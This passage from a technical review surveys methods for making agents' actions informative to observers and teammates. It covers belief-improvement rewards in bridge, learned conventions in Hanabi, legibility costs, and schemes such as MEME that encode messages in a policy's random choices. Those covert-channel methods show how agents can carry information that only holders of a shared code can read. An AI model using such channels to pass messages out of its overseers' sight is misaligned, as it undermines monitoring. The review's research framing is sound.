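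| Reward | Hidden variable | Assumptions about the observer | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimator reward (Enriquez Fernandez and Bird) | Position and velocity, which change | Runs a known filter with the agent's actual policy and dynamics | One filter update per training step |
| Action information (Strouse and colleagues) | Goal, fixed for the episode | Sees states and actions; can decode them using the policy for each goal | Comparison of the policies for all goals at each step |
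| State information (Strouse and colleagues) | Goal, fixed for the episode | Sees states only; knows how often each occurs under each goal | Visit counts for every state and goal |
| Smoother entropy (Molloy and Nair) | Whole path of states | Sees measurements and controls; knows the dynamics and measurement model | Approximate planning over beliefs |
| Observer's belief (Lepers and colleagues) | Goal, state or next action; may change | Uses Bayes' rule with an assumed policy; the agent knows what it saw | Planning over pairs of state and belief |
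| Policy-legible reward (Faria and colleagues) | Goal | Judges each action alone; knows how likely it is under each goal | Solving the task for each goal, then ordinary planning or learning |
| Mirror Agent bonus (Persiani and Hellström) | Which of a fixed set of policies the agent follows | Judges each action alone; has a known model of each policy | No retraining; one correction per possible action |

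## How do teammates use actions as signals?

Unlike the observers described so far, a teammate acts on what it infers, and the team's score depends on both agents. This makes signalling hard to learn. A card player gains nothing from signalling until her partner responds, which the partner can't learn to do until she signals. Two agents that learn only from the team's score can therefore end up ignoring each other's actions. Foerster and colleagues also describe a conflict between exploring and signalling, because an agent has to act fairly randomly to discover good strategies, but random actions make poor signals.

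### Rewarding an improvement in the partner's belief

In Policy Belief Learning, Tian and colleagues pay an agent directly for signals that its partner understands. Each agent has two neural networks. The belief network takes the public information and the partner's past actions, and predicts the partner's private information. The policy network takes this prediction, the agent's own private information and the public information, and returns a probability for each action. The agent's reward is

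r = r_e + α × [KL(x ‖ b*) − KL(x ‖ b_new)]

Here r_e is the game reward and α sets the weight of the communication reward. The agent's true private information is x, the partner's belief about it after the action is b_new, and the partner's best belief so far is b*. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Since x puts all the probability on the truth, KL(x ‖ b) is the negative log of the probability that b assigns to the truth.

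Suppose North holds one of two cards, and South initially considers them equally likely. The divergence is −ln 0.5, or 0.69. If North's action raises South's belief in the true card to 0.8, the divergence falls to 0.22 and North receives a reward of 0.47. With α at 5, this adds 2.35 to the game reward. If North's next action misleads South and the belief falls to 0.4, North loses 0.69 (before multiplying by α). North gets no reward for bringing the belief back to 0.8, because it had already been that high. North therefore can't gain by misleading South and then correcting the error. North's gains can total at most 0.69, whereas Strouse and colleagues' action information rewards the same fact at every step.

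This reward suits private information that stays fixed, as Tian and colleagues assume it does. It would suit the tracking aircraft less well, because an observer's belief about a moving aircraft gets worse between commands. Comparing that belief with the best one so far would penalise the agent for uncertainty caused by the motion.

Training alternates between the two networks. It starts with a policy that ignores the partner. The program plays this policy against itself, records the hidden information and the actions, and trains the belief network to predict the hidden information from the actions. It then keeps the belief network fixed while it trains the policy on the combined reward. The new policy generates games for the next round of belief training, and the cycle repeats. For bridge, Tian and colleagues ran eight cycles, each with 300,000 games for the belief network and 200 policy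 updates. They started α at 5 and gradually reduced it, which gave the game reward more weight over time.

Here an action keeps its meaning for the partner throughout the 200 updates, whereas in the aircraft's training the meaning of a command shifts with every policy update. If strong clubs make an agent slightly more likely to bid clubs, the belief network learns this weak link, and the communication reward then trains the policy to strengthen it. The next belief network can rely on the link more heavily, so a slight tendency can grow into a code.

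### Two card games

The first test is a game introduced by Foerster and colleagues. Two players each receive one of two cards and can't see each other's card. Player 1 chooses one of three actions, and Player 2 sees the choice before acting. To get the best score, Player 1 must choose action C with card 1 and action A with card 2. Policy Belief Learning came close to the best possible score. It did about as well as Foerster and colleagues' Bayesian Action Decoder and much better than a standard policy-gradient method.

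The second test is the bidding stage of bridge. North and South each hold 13 cards and use their bids to agree on a contract, which sets how many tricks they must win and which suit is trumps. The opponents always pass. Tian and colleagues estimate the score of a contract by dealing the remaining cards to the opponents 20 times and averaging the results of perfect play. They then divide by the largest possible score. The initial policy, trained only to predict which contracts would score well, averaged 0.038.

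To find out which parts of the method mattered, they removed them one at a time and compared the resulting players on 30,000 test deals, over six training runs:

- A player that ignored its partner improved quickly but soon stopped improving. The full method overtook it after about 400 updates.
- A player with a belief network but no communication reward (α = 0) bid better than the one that ignored its partner. It also learned faster than the full method at first, but more slowly later on.
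- A player whose belief network was trained only once did worse than the full method.
- Players who could remember only the most recent bid averaged 0.065, which was worse than with the whole bidding history.

The second result shows that interpreting the partner's bids helps even when the partner gets no reward for making them clear. The early delay under the full method is the time the agents take to develop a code.

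Bridge players often summarise a hand in high-card points, counting 4 for an ace, 3 for a king, 2 for a queen and 1 for a jack, which makes 10 for an average hand. When an agent opened with a bid of one spade, its hand had 11.2 points on average, with 4.5 in spades, and its partner's belief averaged 11.1 points, with 4.6 in spades. After an opening pass, the true and believed averages were 5.4 and 5.3. The agents also acted on these beliefs. In one deal, North held only two hearts but bid six hearts after South had bid the suit twice.

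An earlier program, Penetrative Q-Learning, bid well without human bidding knowledge, but it used rules designed for this version of bridge. One of these was a hand-written function for choosing the final contract, and the program performed significantly worse when Tian and colleagues removed that function.

### Judging a signal by one's own belief model

In these card games, the agents share their networks during training, so each can check what the other would believe. People and agents that train separately can't do this. In another version of the method, Tian and colleagues therefore give each agent its own belief network. An agent applies that network to its own past actions and earns a reward when the network's prediction of its private information improves. In effect, the agent assumes that its partner would interpret its actions the same way its own network does.

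One experiment tested the communication reward with two agents, a Guide and a Listener, among three landmarks. Only the Guide knew which landmark was the Listener's goal, and it couldn't send messages. Both agents' shared task reward was the negative of the Listener's distance from the goal. With the communication reward, the Guide learned to move to the goal landmark and the Listener learned to follow. Without it, the Listener learned to ignore the Guide and wait in the middle of the three landmarks. The trained Guide could also work with a Listener that had no belief network and had learned by ordinary reinforcement learning.

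The two belief networks learned from different data, but both learned to predict a naive agent's goal from its movements, so both were likely to treat a nearby landmark as the agent's probable goal. If the Listener had learned from agents that avoid their goals, the Guide would have misled it while still earning the communication reward. Tian and colleagues leave open how different two agents' belief models can be before the method fails.

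### Reserving actions as code symbols

A bid in bridge may become the final contract, so players can't give it any meaning they like. Some games have actions with fewer consequences. In *Learning to Communicate Through Implicit Communication Channels*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) call an action a *scouting action* if it mainly reveals information and either doesn't change the situation or changes it the same way whichever scouting action the agent picks. One example is a hint in Hanabi, which tells a teammate which of her own unseen cards have a certain colour or rank, and always uses up one hint token.

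Teammates can learn both from what a scouting action reveals and from the agent's decision to choose it over the others. The Implicit Channel Protocol uses that choice as a code. At each step, the agent either takes an ordinary action or sends a message. A separate network selects the message, and the team's shared table converts it into a scouting action. Teammates who see the action look up the message in the same table, so they don't have to infer it from the sender's policy. The messages have no meaning at first, so the agents still have to learn together when to send each one and how to respond. Wang and colleagues either fill in the table at random before training or let the agents first practise with a direct channel and assign the messages to actions afterwards.

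In the game Guessing Numbers, each of three players has a digit that only the other two can see. On each turn, a player either uses her only guess at her own digit or gives a public hint, which shows whether one of the seven segments of a teammate's digit would be lit on a calculator display. With a random table, the game lasted 8.63 turns on average, compared with about 12.4 for two versions of a standard team-learning method. Three of those turns are guesses, so players gave about 5.6 hints on average, compared with 9.4 for the standard method.

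A player can choose between 14 hints, seven for each teammate, so the choice of hint can convey up to 3.8 bits. That is enough to identify one digit out of ten, which takes 3.3 bits. The literal content of a hint is the answer to a yes-or-no question, which gives at most 1 bit.

One hint can reveal two digits. Suppose Ann sees that Ben has 7 and Cara has 5. She adds them and signals the last digit of the sum, 2. Ben sees Cara's 5 and works out that he has 7, while Cara sees Ben's 7 and works out that she has 5. If Ben then uses a hint to signal Ann's digit, the game can end in five turns. The learned code is much slower, at 8.63 turns.

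Wang and colleagues build the same trick, which comes from puzzles about guessing the colour of one's own hat, into their agents for four-player Hanabi. The agents averaged 24.91 points out of 25 and got a perfect score in 91% of games, compared with 23.81 and 41% for the Simplified Action Decoder (SAD), the best previous learning method they cite. However, the agents' results come from the best of several training runs, and a program that searches through possible moves had already reached 24.96. The trick also needs several receivers. According to Foerster and colleagues, similar codes nearly solve five-player Hanabi but score only 17.8 with two players.

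A third game, Revealing Goals, has four agents on a 5 × 5 grid. Each sees the others' goals but not its own, and at every step either moves or reveals a neighbouring cell to everyone. The team scores a point whenever an agent reaches its goal. Over 50 steps, the protocol with a random table scored 2.17 times as much as the standard methods.

The protocol works only if the agents have scouting actions, and Wang and colleagues leave other tasks to future work. A tracking aircraft has no obvious scouting actions, because every change of bank alters its path. But if the observer receives the pseudocontrol, values too large to visibly change the bank could serve as code symbols.

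### When does a legible leader help?

Faria and colleagues tested whether a team finishes sooner if one member acts legibly. A leader knows the order in which the team must deal with its targets, and a follower has to infer the next target from the leader's movements. The researchers compared a leader that maximised the policy-legible reward, which favours actions distinctive of the true goal, with one that followed the best policy for the task. They trained the legible leader alongside a teammate whose policy was already fixed.

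In the first task, two agents collect six food items, each of which requires both agents. The teams were tested on about 250 layouts for each of seven grid sizes. Teams with a legible leader needed significantly fewer steps on five of the sizes. On the 5 × 5 and 8 × 8 grids, the difference was only about one step (38 instead of 39, and 54 instead of 55). The follower identified each item half a step to one step sooner on grids up to 8 × 8, and about 8 to 17 steps sooner on larger grids. Faria and colleagues describe the improvement in identification as significant for every size, but the p-value for the 5 × 5 grid is 0.08, above their threshold of 0.05.

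In the second task, two hunters have to surround seven prey that keep as far away from them as possible:

| Grid | Steps to catch all prey, task-only leader | Steps to catch all prey, legible leader | Did the follower identify the prey sooner? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10 | 113 | 90 | Yes |
| 15 × 15 | about 135 | about 135 | Yes |
| 20 × 20 | about 315 | about 315 | No |

On the 15 × 15 grid, the follower understood the leader sooner when the leader acted legibly, but the team was no faster. Faria and colleagues suggest that the prey use the extra space to group together while the leader makes its intentions clear, and that they have less time to do so when the leader heads straight for its target. Food items don't move, so a detour only adds steps. Faria and colleagues propose that a leader could act legibly while the prey are spread out and switch to the direct approach when the prey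 begin to gather.

### Codes that strangers can't read

The philosopher David Lewis called a shared rule of this kind a *convention*. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (2026) summarises his definition as a self-sustaining regularity that solves a coordination problem with several possible solutions. Driving on the left is an example, since it works as well as driving on the right if everyone drives on the same side.

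The card game Hanabi became the standard test of such signalling conventions. The players try to lay out cards of each colour in order from 1 to 5, for a maximum of 25 points. *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019) points out that with a convention, even the absence of a signal is informative. If players always give a certain hint in a certain situation, a player who doesn't receive it knows that the situation hasn't arisen.

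In the Bayesian Action Decoder, Foerster and colleagues let the team choose a new code on every turn. A shared policy, based only on what all the players know, selects a rule that assigns an action to every set of cards the acting player might see. The player follows the rule, and the others use the rule and the action to eliminate possible hands. They all know the rule because they run the same policy with the same random seed. This method averaged 24.174 points in two-player Hanabi. About 40% of the information that players had about their cards came from conventions. In one convention, a hint of "red" or "yellow" meant that the newest card was safe to play, and the partner responded by playing that card more than 80% of the time.

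A player from another team would take the hint "red" to mean only that certain cards are red. *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) calls this *grounded* information, because it would be just as true if a random player had given the hint. In the paper's simplest example, Alice sees a pet, either a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which it is. His guess earns 10 points if it is right and loses 10 if it is wrong. Alice can switch on a lamp without losing points, give up 5 points to remove the barrier that blocks Bob's view, or end the game and earn 1 point.

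Pairs that train together use the lamp and score 10, but about half of them switch it on for a cat and the rest for a dog. When Hu and colleagues mixed Alices and Bobs from ten training runs, roughly half the new pairs scored 10 and the other half lost 10, for an average of about zero. Removing the barrier earns only 5, but it works with any partner.

Off-belief learning leads agents to the second solution. An agent interprets all past actions as though a fixed policy π₀ had chosen them, but expects future actions to come from the policy it is learning. If π₀ acts at random, Bob learns nothing from the lamp, so Alice has no reason to use it. She can still count on Bob to make a sensible guess once he sees the pet. To train such an agent, the program samples a hidden state that would be likely if π₀ had chosen the past actions, then simulates play from there to the agent's next turn, with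 the partner following the current policy. It values the agent's action at the reward earned up to that turn plus the agent's current estimate of the reward still to come. Hu and colleagues prove that a given π₀ leads to only one policy, so separate training runs should produce the same policy.

They then repeat the process with the learned policy as the new π₀. The second-level agent assumes that its partner has been making sensible, literal moves, and can draw conclusions from them. For example, if the partner passes up a move that looks good, there is probably a hidden reason. The agents thus acquire conventions gradually, all from the same starting point. The average scores in two-player Hanabi were:

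| Method | Partner from the same run | Partner from another run | Partner that imitates human play |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 | 0.83 |
| Other-Play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

Other-Play prevents agents from building codes on interchangeable features such as the five colours, but the designer has to list these features, and other arbitrary codes remain possible. At level 1, agents can score nearly 21 points with no conventions. By level 4, off-belief learning has recovered almost all of the remaining points, and its agents still understand partners from other runs. The SAD agents have a different network design, so their scores are not exactly comparable, but that could hardly explain a drop from 23.97 to 2.52.

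Recent work has looked more closely at what these tests measure. The usual test pairs agents trained by the same program from different random seeds. Agents built by strangers would also differ in the details of their programs, and *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (2026) examines how well the methods work despite such differences. A score also doesn't show which convention two partners disagree about. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* tests whether programs that imitate human players preserve individual conventions, and *The Convention Gap* (2026) checks whether existing agents depart from a literal reading of the game. The latter also describes two projects from 2025, in which Dizdarević and colleagues built stand-ins for human partners from games on a public Hanabi site, and Bredell and colleagues added human-style conventions to an agent's list of actions.

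*Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) applies such tests to agents based on large language models. One test is a small two-card game with altered payoffs. As in the lamp game, it has two equally good, opposite codes and a safe option. By contrast, the payoffs in the two-card game that Tian and colleagues used determine which action must stand for which card, so even strangers could work out the same code.

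### Should teammates train together?

The SAD scores are a good argument for Enriquez Fernandez and Bird's proposal to train agents separately and share their policies before a task. If an operator replaces one member of a jointly trained team with an equally capable agent from another training run, the team may stop working altogether until the operator retrains all the agents.

The aircraft's commands are a code in this sense, because they reveal its position only to an observer who knows the policy. A level-1 off-belief agent that saw a 20-degree bank would learn how the aircraft is turning, but not where it is. Sharing the policy gives the observer the code, and it requires sending little data because a network with four inputs, 256 hidden units and one output has only 1,537 parameters, including biases.

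Knowing a partner's code doesn't guarantee good teamwork, however. If two SAD agents from different runs exchanged policies, each could work out what the other's hints meant, but would still choose its own actions as if its old partner would interpret them. The aircraft avoids this problem because its actions carry out its own task and nobody has to reply. A second aircraft would need only a controller that takes the first one's position and velocity as inputs. Designers can build that controller without knowing how the first aircraft was trained. Enriquez Fernandez and Bird expect it to work with the estimated state, but no second aircraft acted on the estimate in their simulations. The evidence for joint training is stronger here because the bridge and Hanabi scores measure the whole team's performance.

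Joint training can also teach agents which information their partners need. As α falls during bridge training, a signal has to improve the contract to be worth making. The aircraft's estimator reward initially weighted all four state variables equally, regardless of what a second aircraft might need. If the second aircraft only had to avoid a collision, the first aircraft's position might matter more than its exact velocity. A designer could change the weights, but would have to know the second aircraft's task before training the first.

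The separation becomes harder to maintain if the aircraft respond to each other. If the first aircraft turns to avoid the second, its command depends on where it believes the second is, so an observer interpreting the command must also estimate that belief. The second aircraft's command depends on its belief about the first, and so on. Foerster and colleagues avoid this regress with a public belief, which every player calculates the same way from shared information. Two aircraft could try something similar by each running the same pair of filters on both streams of commands. They would have to start with identical estimates and receive every command, and each would have to act on the public estimate of the other aircraft, even if it had better private information.

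Off-belief learning is another way to train agents separately, since they can learn compatible policies without exchanging them. But Hu and colleagues' proof that there is only one solution assumes that the agents take turns. If two agents act at the same time and score only when they make the same choice, separate training runs can settle on different choices. The agents' designers can remove this ambiguity by treating one agent as though it moved first, provided they agree on which one.

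## How much task performance does it cost?

The tracking aircraft lost about 1.2% of its task reward when trained to make its hidden state easier to estimate. Other agents in the studies above lost far more or nothing. The loss depends on how many good ways there are to do the task and on how the designer balances the two aims in training.

### A weight or a limit

Let T(π) be a policy's average task return, meaning its total task reward over an episode. Let L(π) be its score on some measure of readability, such as bits of information or the negative of the estimation error. Most of the methods described so far maximise a weighted sum:

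T(π) + β × L(π)

A designer could instead maximise readability among the policies that still do the task well enough:

maximise L(π) subject to T(π) ≥ T* − V

Here T* is the best achievable task return and V is the loss the designer will accept.

In the sum, gains in readability can offset losses in task reward. Suppose one policy earns 100 from the task and 20 from readability, and another earns 70 and 60. With β = 1, the second policy has the higher total, 130 instead of 120, so training favors it, and a designer who watches only the total sees an improvement. Enriquez Fernandez and Bird point out this risk in their own reward, so they also compared the task rewards separately. A limit with V = 10 would rule out the second policy if 100 is the best achievable return.

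It can also be hard to predict how much task return an agent will lose at a given β. *IncentRL* (2026) gives an example, although its extra term is a penalty based on preferences and not a reward for readability. An agent can choose an action that earns 1 point and incurs a penalty of β × 1.39, or one that earns nothing and incurs no penalty. The agent takes the first action and loses no task reward until β reaches about 0.72, then switches and loses all of it. The switch can't be predicted from the total (reward minus penalty), which declines steadily from 1 at β = 0 to 0.65 at 0.25, 0.31 at 0.5 and 0 at 0.75.

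To set a limit, the designer needs to estimate T*, usually by training a task-only policy first. If that policy is poorly trained, the estimate is too low and the limit is too lenient.

### When readability is free

If several policies earn the best task return, adding a readability reward can determine which one the agent learns without lowering that return. For example, the aircraft's task reward depends only on its distance from the target, so circling clockwise earns as much as circling anticlockwise. An observer could infer one fixed fact from the direction, such as which of two missions the aircraft is on. If only one policy earns the best return, any change to it lowers the return.

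Enriquez Fernandez and Bird compare using the estimator reward to select among nearly equally good policies to using the *null space* in linear control. There, a matrix B converts a list of controls into their effect on the system, and its null space contains the changes to the controls that have no effect. If two pumps fill a tank, only their total flow affects the water level, so an operator can turn one pump up and the other down by the same amount without changing the level. The operator can therefore choose the split between the pumps to serve another purpose.

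The aircraft has only one control, so the freedom comes from choosing among policies, not from choosing among commands at a given moment. The comparison is also approximate because the two policies earned slightly different task rewards.

### A choice between two routes

Suppose an agent has a hidden bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and it can reach its destination by a route of 10 steps or one of 12. An agent rewarded only for the task always takes the short route, which reveals nothing about the bit. To reveal the bit, the agent can take the long route with probability q when the bit is 1, and the short route otherwise. The long route adds 2 steps, so the agent takes ½ × 2 × q = q extra steps on average.

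An observer who sees the long route knows that the bit is 1, and one who sees the short route should guess 0. That guess is wrong whenever the agent took the short route with a bit of 1.

| q | Average cost in steps | Information in bits | Observer's error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.14 | 37.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.31 | 25% |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 12.5% |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0% |

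The error rate falls in proportion to the loss in task performance, but the information conveyed rises more slowly at first. At q = 0.5, the agent incurs half the maximum performance loss and removes half of the errors, but conveys less than a third of the information. A designer would therefore consider this trade-off fair when measuring errors but poor when measuring bits.

The agent can convey more information if it and the observer agree on a schedule. Suppose it uses the full code (q = 1) on every second trip and always takes the short route on the others, and the observer knows which trips are which. The agent still takes an average of half an extra step per trip, and the average error rate is still 25%, but it now conveys 0.5 bits per trip instead of 0.31. With q = 0.5 on every trip, the observer can't tell whether a short route means 0 or means that the agent didn't signal.

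If β is the number of steps that one bit is worth, the weighted sum in this example is highest at q = 0 when β is below 1 and at q = 1 when β is above 1, so maximizing it would never single out q = 0.5. A designer who can accept losing half a step on average would have to set that as a limit.

### Coding a message into a policy's random choices

Sokota, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2021), in *Communicating via Markov Decision Processes*, study the trade-off for a message that is unrelated to the task. A sender receives the message and performs the task. A receiver then looks at the sender's states and actions and guesses the message. Together they maximise

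average of [task reward + ζ × (1 if the guess is right, otherwise 0)]

where ζ is the value of a correct guess.

In the smallest example, there are two equally likely messages and three actions, which earn 4, 3 and 0, and a correct guess by the receiver adds ζ. If the sender always takes the best action, it earns 4 and the receiver guesses correctly half the time, for a total of 4 + ζ/2. If the sender uses the second-best action for one of the messages, it earns 3.5 on average and the receiver is always right, for a total of 3.5 + ζ. Signalling therefore gives the higher total when ζ is greater than 1. Two agents that learn independently may never discover this, for the same reason that card players can end up ignoring each other's actions.

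Sokota and colleagues' method, MEME, first trains a policy for the task alone, with a bonus for randomness like the one in soft actor-critic. Then, while the sender is acting, MEME matches actions to messages, making each action as informative as it can without changing the policy's overall probability of any action.

Suppose the receiver considers two messages equally likely. If the policy turns left or right with equal probability, the sender can turn left for one message and right for the other, which conveys one bit. If the policy turns left 75% of the time, the sender can turn left every time for the first message and half the time for the second. This is the two-route code with q = 0.5, so it conveys 0.31 bits.

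Averaged over all messages, the sender earns exactly as much task reward as the random policy would. It may earn less for a particular message, just as the two-route agent with q = 0.5 takes 10 steps when its bit is 0 but averages 11 when it is 1. The random policy may earn less than the best policy. Communicating therefore lowers the average reward by the same amount as acting randomly, and the designer controls that amount by changing the size of the randomness bonus.

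Sokota and colleagues first tested MEME on a 4 × 4 grid, where the sender had to reach the opposite corner within 8 moves; the shortest route takes 6. At least 316 routes meet the deadline, and all of them earn the full reward, so a sender could in principle identify any one of 128 messages without losing any reward. MEME achieved optimal or nearly optimal results on both the task and the message.

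The comparison method was ordinary reinforcement learning with a receiver that calculated the exact probability of each message from the sender's current policy. It also did well with 8 and 32 messages, but with 128 the receiver identified the message only slightly more than half the time, although enough free routes were still available. The shortfall came from the learning method, not from a conflict between the task and the message. Measuring the trade-off on trained agents can therefore overstate how much task performance agents must give up to be readable.

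The larger tests used two standard control problems, balancing a pole on a moving cart and playing the video game Pong. The messages were black-and-white images of 256 pixels for the cart and 484 for Pong. The sender had only two actions in each task, so it could convey at most 1 bit per step and had no spare actions to use as signals. With suitable settings, the receiver recovered every pixel while the sender earned the maximum score in both tasks, averaged over 10 runs.

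When the researchers replaced 5% of the sender's actions with random ones, the cart still earned the maximum score, but the image had a few wrong pixels. In Pong, the image stayed perfect, but the sender won only about 80% of its games. When half the actions were random, MEME failed both to perform the task and to communicate the message.

The aircraft's commands also have a random component, which its filter treats only as noise. This component could carry information instead, as it does in MEME. Sokota and colleagues' guarantee about task reward wouldn't carry over directly, though. Their messages are fixed before the task begins and don't affect which actions are good, whereas an aircraft's position keeps changing and determines which commands it should give.

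### The price of a bit in a control system

For some simple control systems, a formula gives the exact loss in task performance. *Implicit Communication in Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control Systems* (Chen and Gunduz, 2025) considers a controller that keeps a system near a set point despite random disturbances. The controller incurs a penalty that grows with the square of the system's deviation and of the control effort. A receiver tries to decode a message from the system's movements.

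If J* is the lowest possible average cost, the controller may spend up to J* + V. With one state variable and one control, the most it can communicate, in bits per step, is

C(V) = ½ log₂[1 + V ÷ (J* + c)]

where c is the control effort it would take to produce the random disturbances deliberately. Suppose control effort is free, so that c is zero. Accepting a 10% higher cost then buys about 0.07 bits per step, or more than 27 bits over 400 steps. Doubling the cost buys 0.5 bits per step, and a full bit per step requires four times the original cost. Each further bit is more expensive than the last, whereas in the two-route example the last bits were the cheapest.

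The best strategy is to calculate the ordinary control and add a small signal that contains the message. The system responds to the signal as it would to an extra disturbance, which raises the cost. With several controls, the controller puts most of the signal where it adds little to the cost and stands out from the noise. If a control can move the system in a way that doesn't affect the cost, the formula allows unlimited communication without raising the cost, though a real machine would reach its physical limits.

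Chen and Gunduz's formula assumes that both sides see the state exactly and that the message is long enough for efficient coding. When their observations are noisy, the paper gives only a lower bound on the capacity. The formula also applies to a message chosen in advance, so it doesn't show how much performance the controller would lose by revealing its own hidden state.

### What happens as the weight increases

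Where no formula exists, researchers can train or run the agent with several weights and measure task performance and readability separately. Persiani and Hellström did this for their tunnel agent. Raising the weight α from 1 to 2 left its legibility unchanged but reduced the share of tunnels it completed from 95% to 92%. A designer who tried only α = 2 would not have known that a lower weight gave the same legibility and better task performance.

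*Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (2026) cites earlier work in which a planner could keep making its plans more legible by accepting less efficient ones. With such measures of legibility, the designer almost always has to choose a balance between legibility and efficiency.

Some robot policies let the user adjust this balance after training. The one in *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) can produce movements ranging from ambiguous to highly legible. In a two-dimensional task where a robot reaches for one of two blocks, its most legible setting scored 1.96 on a measure of legibility for the red block and 1.65 for the green block, compared with 1.54 and 1.23 for a policy that ignored legibility. Both policies reached the block every time. However, the success rate doesn't measure how long the movements took, so legibility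 may still have reduced performance in the way it does for the two-route agent.

A robot can also save effort by being legible only when its goal would otherwise be unclear. If two objects are far apart, even the most direct movement towards one of them is easy to interpret. *Encoding Predictability and Legibility for Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy* (2026) describes a policy that is meant to move legibly in ambiguous scenes and efficiently elsewhere. The policy was tested on reaching for blocks and on driving a small robot to one of two goals in a room, with 200 recorded demonstrations for each task. An earlier method in the same comparison always chose the most legible movement, even when the goal was already clear.

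### When a team recovers the cost

Signalling can save the team more steps than it adds when a partner uses the information. Suppose the two-route agent has a partner who must guess its bit, and a wrong guess adds 6 steps to the team's task. Without a signal, the partner is wrong half the time, which adds 3 steps on average. If the agent always signals, it takes 1 extra step and the partner never guesses wrong, so the team saves 2 steps on average. Signalling helps here whenever a wrong guess adds more than 2 steps. The designer doesn't have to choose a weight for readability, because the team's task determines the value of the information. But a better-informed partner doesn't always make the team faster, as Faria and colleagues' hunting task showed.

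Chen and Gündüz (2026), in *The Control Plant as A Communication Channel*, study a team that gains much more from signaling than it loses. A leader and a follower jointly control a system and can both see its state, but only the leader knows the target. The leader adds a signal to its control inputs, and the follower works out the target from the system's movements.

At each step, the signal encodes the remaining error in the follower's estimate of the target. The leader knows this error because it sees the same movements as the follower and can calculate the follower's estimate. If the signal is as strong as the random disturbances, the variance of the error halves at every step. The leader bases the rest of its control on the follower's estimate rather than the true target, which makes the signal easy to separate but means the leader controls the system less well at first.

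Chen and Gündüz compared this method with a leader that acted alone and with a team whose leader could send the target directly to the follower. In simulations with three targets, averaged over 50 runs, the leader acting alone typically had more than twice the cost of the team with direct communication. The team that signalled through its actions had a cost close to that of the team with direct communication, even though its leader had to disturb the system to send the signal. In another system, where neither agent could reach the target without the other's help, a team with no communication failed, while the signalling team came close to the lowest possible cost.

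Chen and Gündüz also tried a simple rule that started with a strong signal and reduced its power by 12% at each step. The follower's error fell faster under this rule than under the optimised signal, but the system approached the target more slowly because the strong early signals disturbed it more. A reward such as the aircraft's, which favours small estimation error at every step, could therefore encourage an agent to signal more strongly at the start than its team needs.

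## Can people, monitors and eavesdroppers read such an agent?

An agent trained this way gives up some performance to be readable to the observer its designers had in mind. In Enriquez Fernandez and Bird's tests, that observer has the exact policy and dynamics and receives every command. A real observer may have an old copy of the policy, miss some of the actions, or be a person with no copy.

### When the observer's model is wrong

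In the earlier one-variable example, the filter estimates only the aircraft's distance east of the target, and the expected pseudocontrol rises by 0.006 per metre. Suppose retraining raises the expected pseudocontrol by 0.12 at every distance, but the observer keeps its copy of the old policy. An aircraft at 100 m now gives the commands the old policy would have given at 120 m, so the filter settles on 120 m. After a hundred commands from the same distance, the filter's calculated standard deviation is about 3 m, but its estimate is still 20 m off. The observer can't detect the problem by checking its predictions against the commands, because the predictions for 120 m match the commands.

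The error here is the shift in the command divided by the slope, which is how steeply the command rises with distance. If the slope were twice as steep, the same shift would cause an error of only 10 m. Training for readability tends to make commands respond more strongly to the state, so it may also make the estimate less sensitive to a small constant shift. But if retraining moved the whole pattern of commands 20 m to the west, the estimate would be 20 m off whatever the slope.

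Observers can allow for such changes if they know one may have happened. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) proves that an observer who knows an agent's policy and the rules of its environment can form calibrated beliefs about the state. (If beliefs are calibrated, things believed with 80% confidence are true 80% of the time.) Instead of knowing the policy, the observer can have a calibrated belief about which policy the agent follows, or know the agent's initial policy and the rule by which it changes.

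In the near-and-far example, suppose the observer thinks there is a 10% chance that someone has swapped the agent's two probabilities. One left turn raises the belief in "near" to 0.75, compared with 0.82 for an observer who is sure of the old policy. If the agent keeps turning left nine times out of ten, the belief levels off at 0.9, because a far agent with the swapped policy behaves exactly like a near agent with the old one.

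A filter with the wrong model of the aircraft's dynamics makes a different kind of error. If a steady wind pushes the aircraft east at 3 m/s and the filter doesn't allow for it, each half-second prediction adds 1.5 m of westward error. If the commands let the filter correct 5% of its error at each step, its estimate eventually trails the aircraft by about 29 m. If the filter corrects only 2%, as an overconfident one might, the estimate trails by about 74 m. The observer could add the wind to the list of unknowns, but the commands would then have to reveal six numbers instead of four.

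An observer may also misjudge what the agent knows about its surroundings. *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* describes a robot that searches a building full of toxic gas while a commander follows it on a map. The robot can detect obstacles that aren't on the map, so the commander may mistake a detour around rubble for a change of destination. The robot therefore plans with a model of what the commander believes about it, and drives over some of the obstacles so that it doesn't seem to be heading for another room.

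The paper also simulates observers who miss some of the robot's actions or their details. The planner generates 200 possible plans and picks the most legible. In a delivery problem, this plan was 3.08 times as legible as the most efficient plan when the observer saw everything. The ratio fell to 1.70 when the observer missed 20% of the information and to 1.15 at 80%. In a block-stacking problem, the ratio rose from 2.44 to 3.03 at 20% and then fell to 1.59 at 80%. These figures are optimistic because the planner accounted for the observer's gaps when choosing the plan, and the observer was a program.

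### What the actions reveal to different observers

Some of these losses come from the signal itself, and no estimator can recover them. Emmons and colleagues compare signals using a definition based on work by the statistician David Blackwell. Signal A is at most as informative as signal B if someone could produce A from B without knowing the state, by discarding detail or adding random noise. By this definition, the aircraft's bank angle is at most as informative as its pseudocontrol, and a reading of the bank angle with a 1-degree error is at most as informative as the exact angle. An ideal observer with binoculars therefore can't do better than one who receives the commands.

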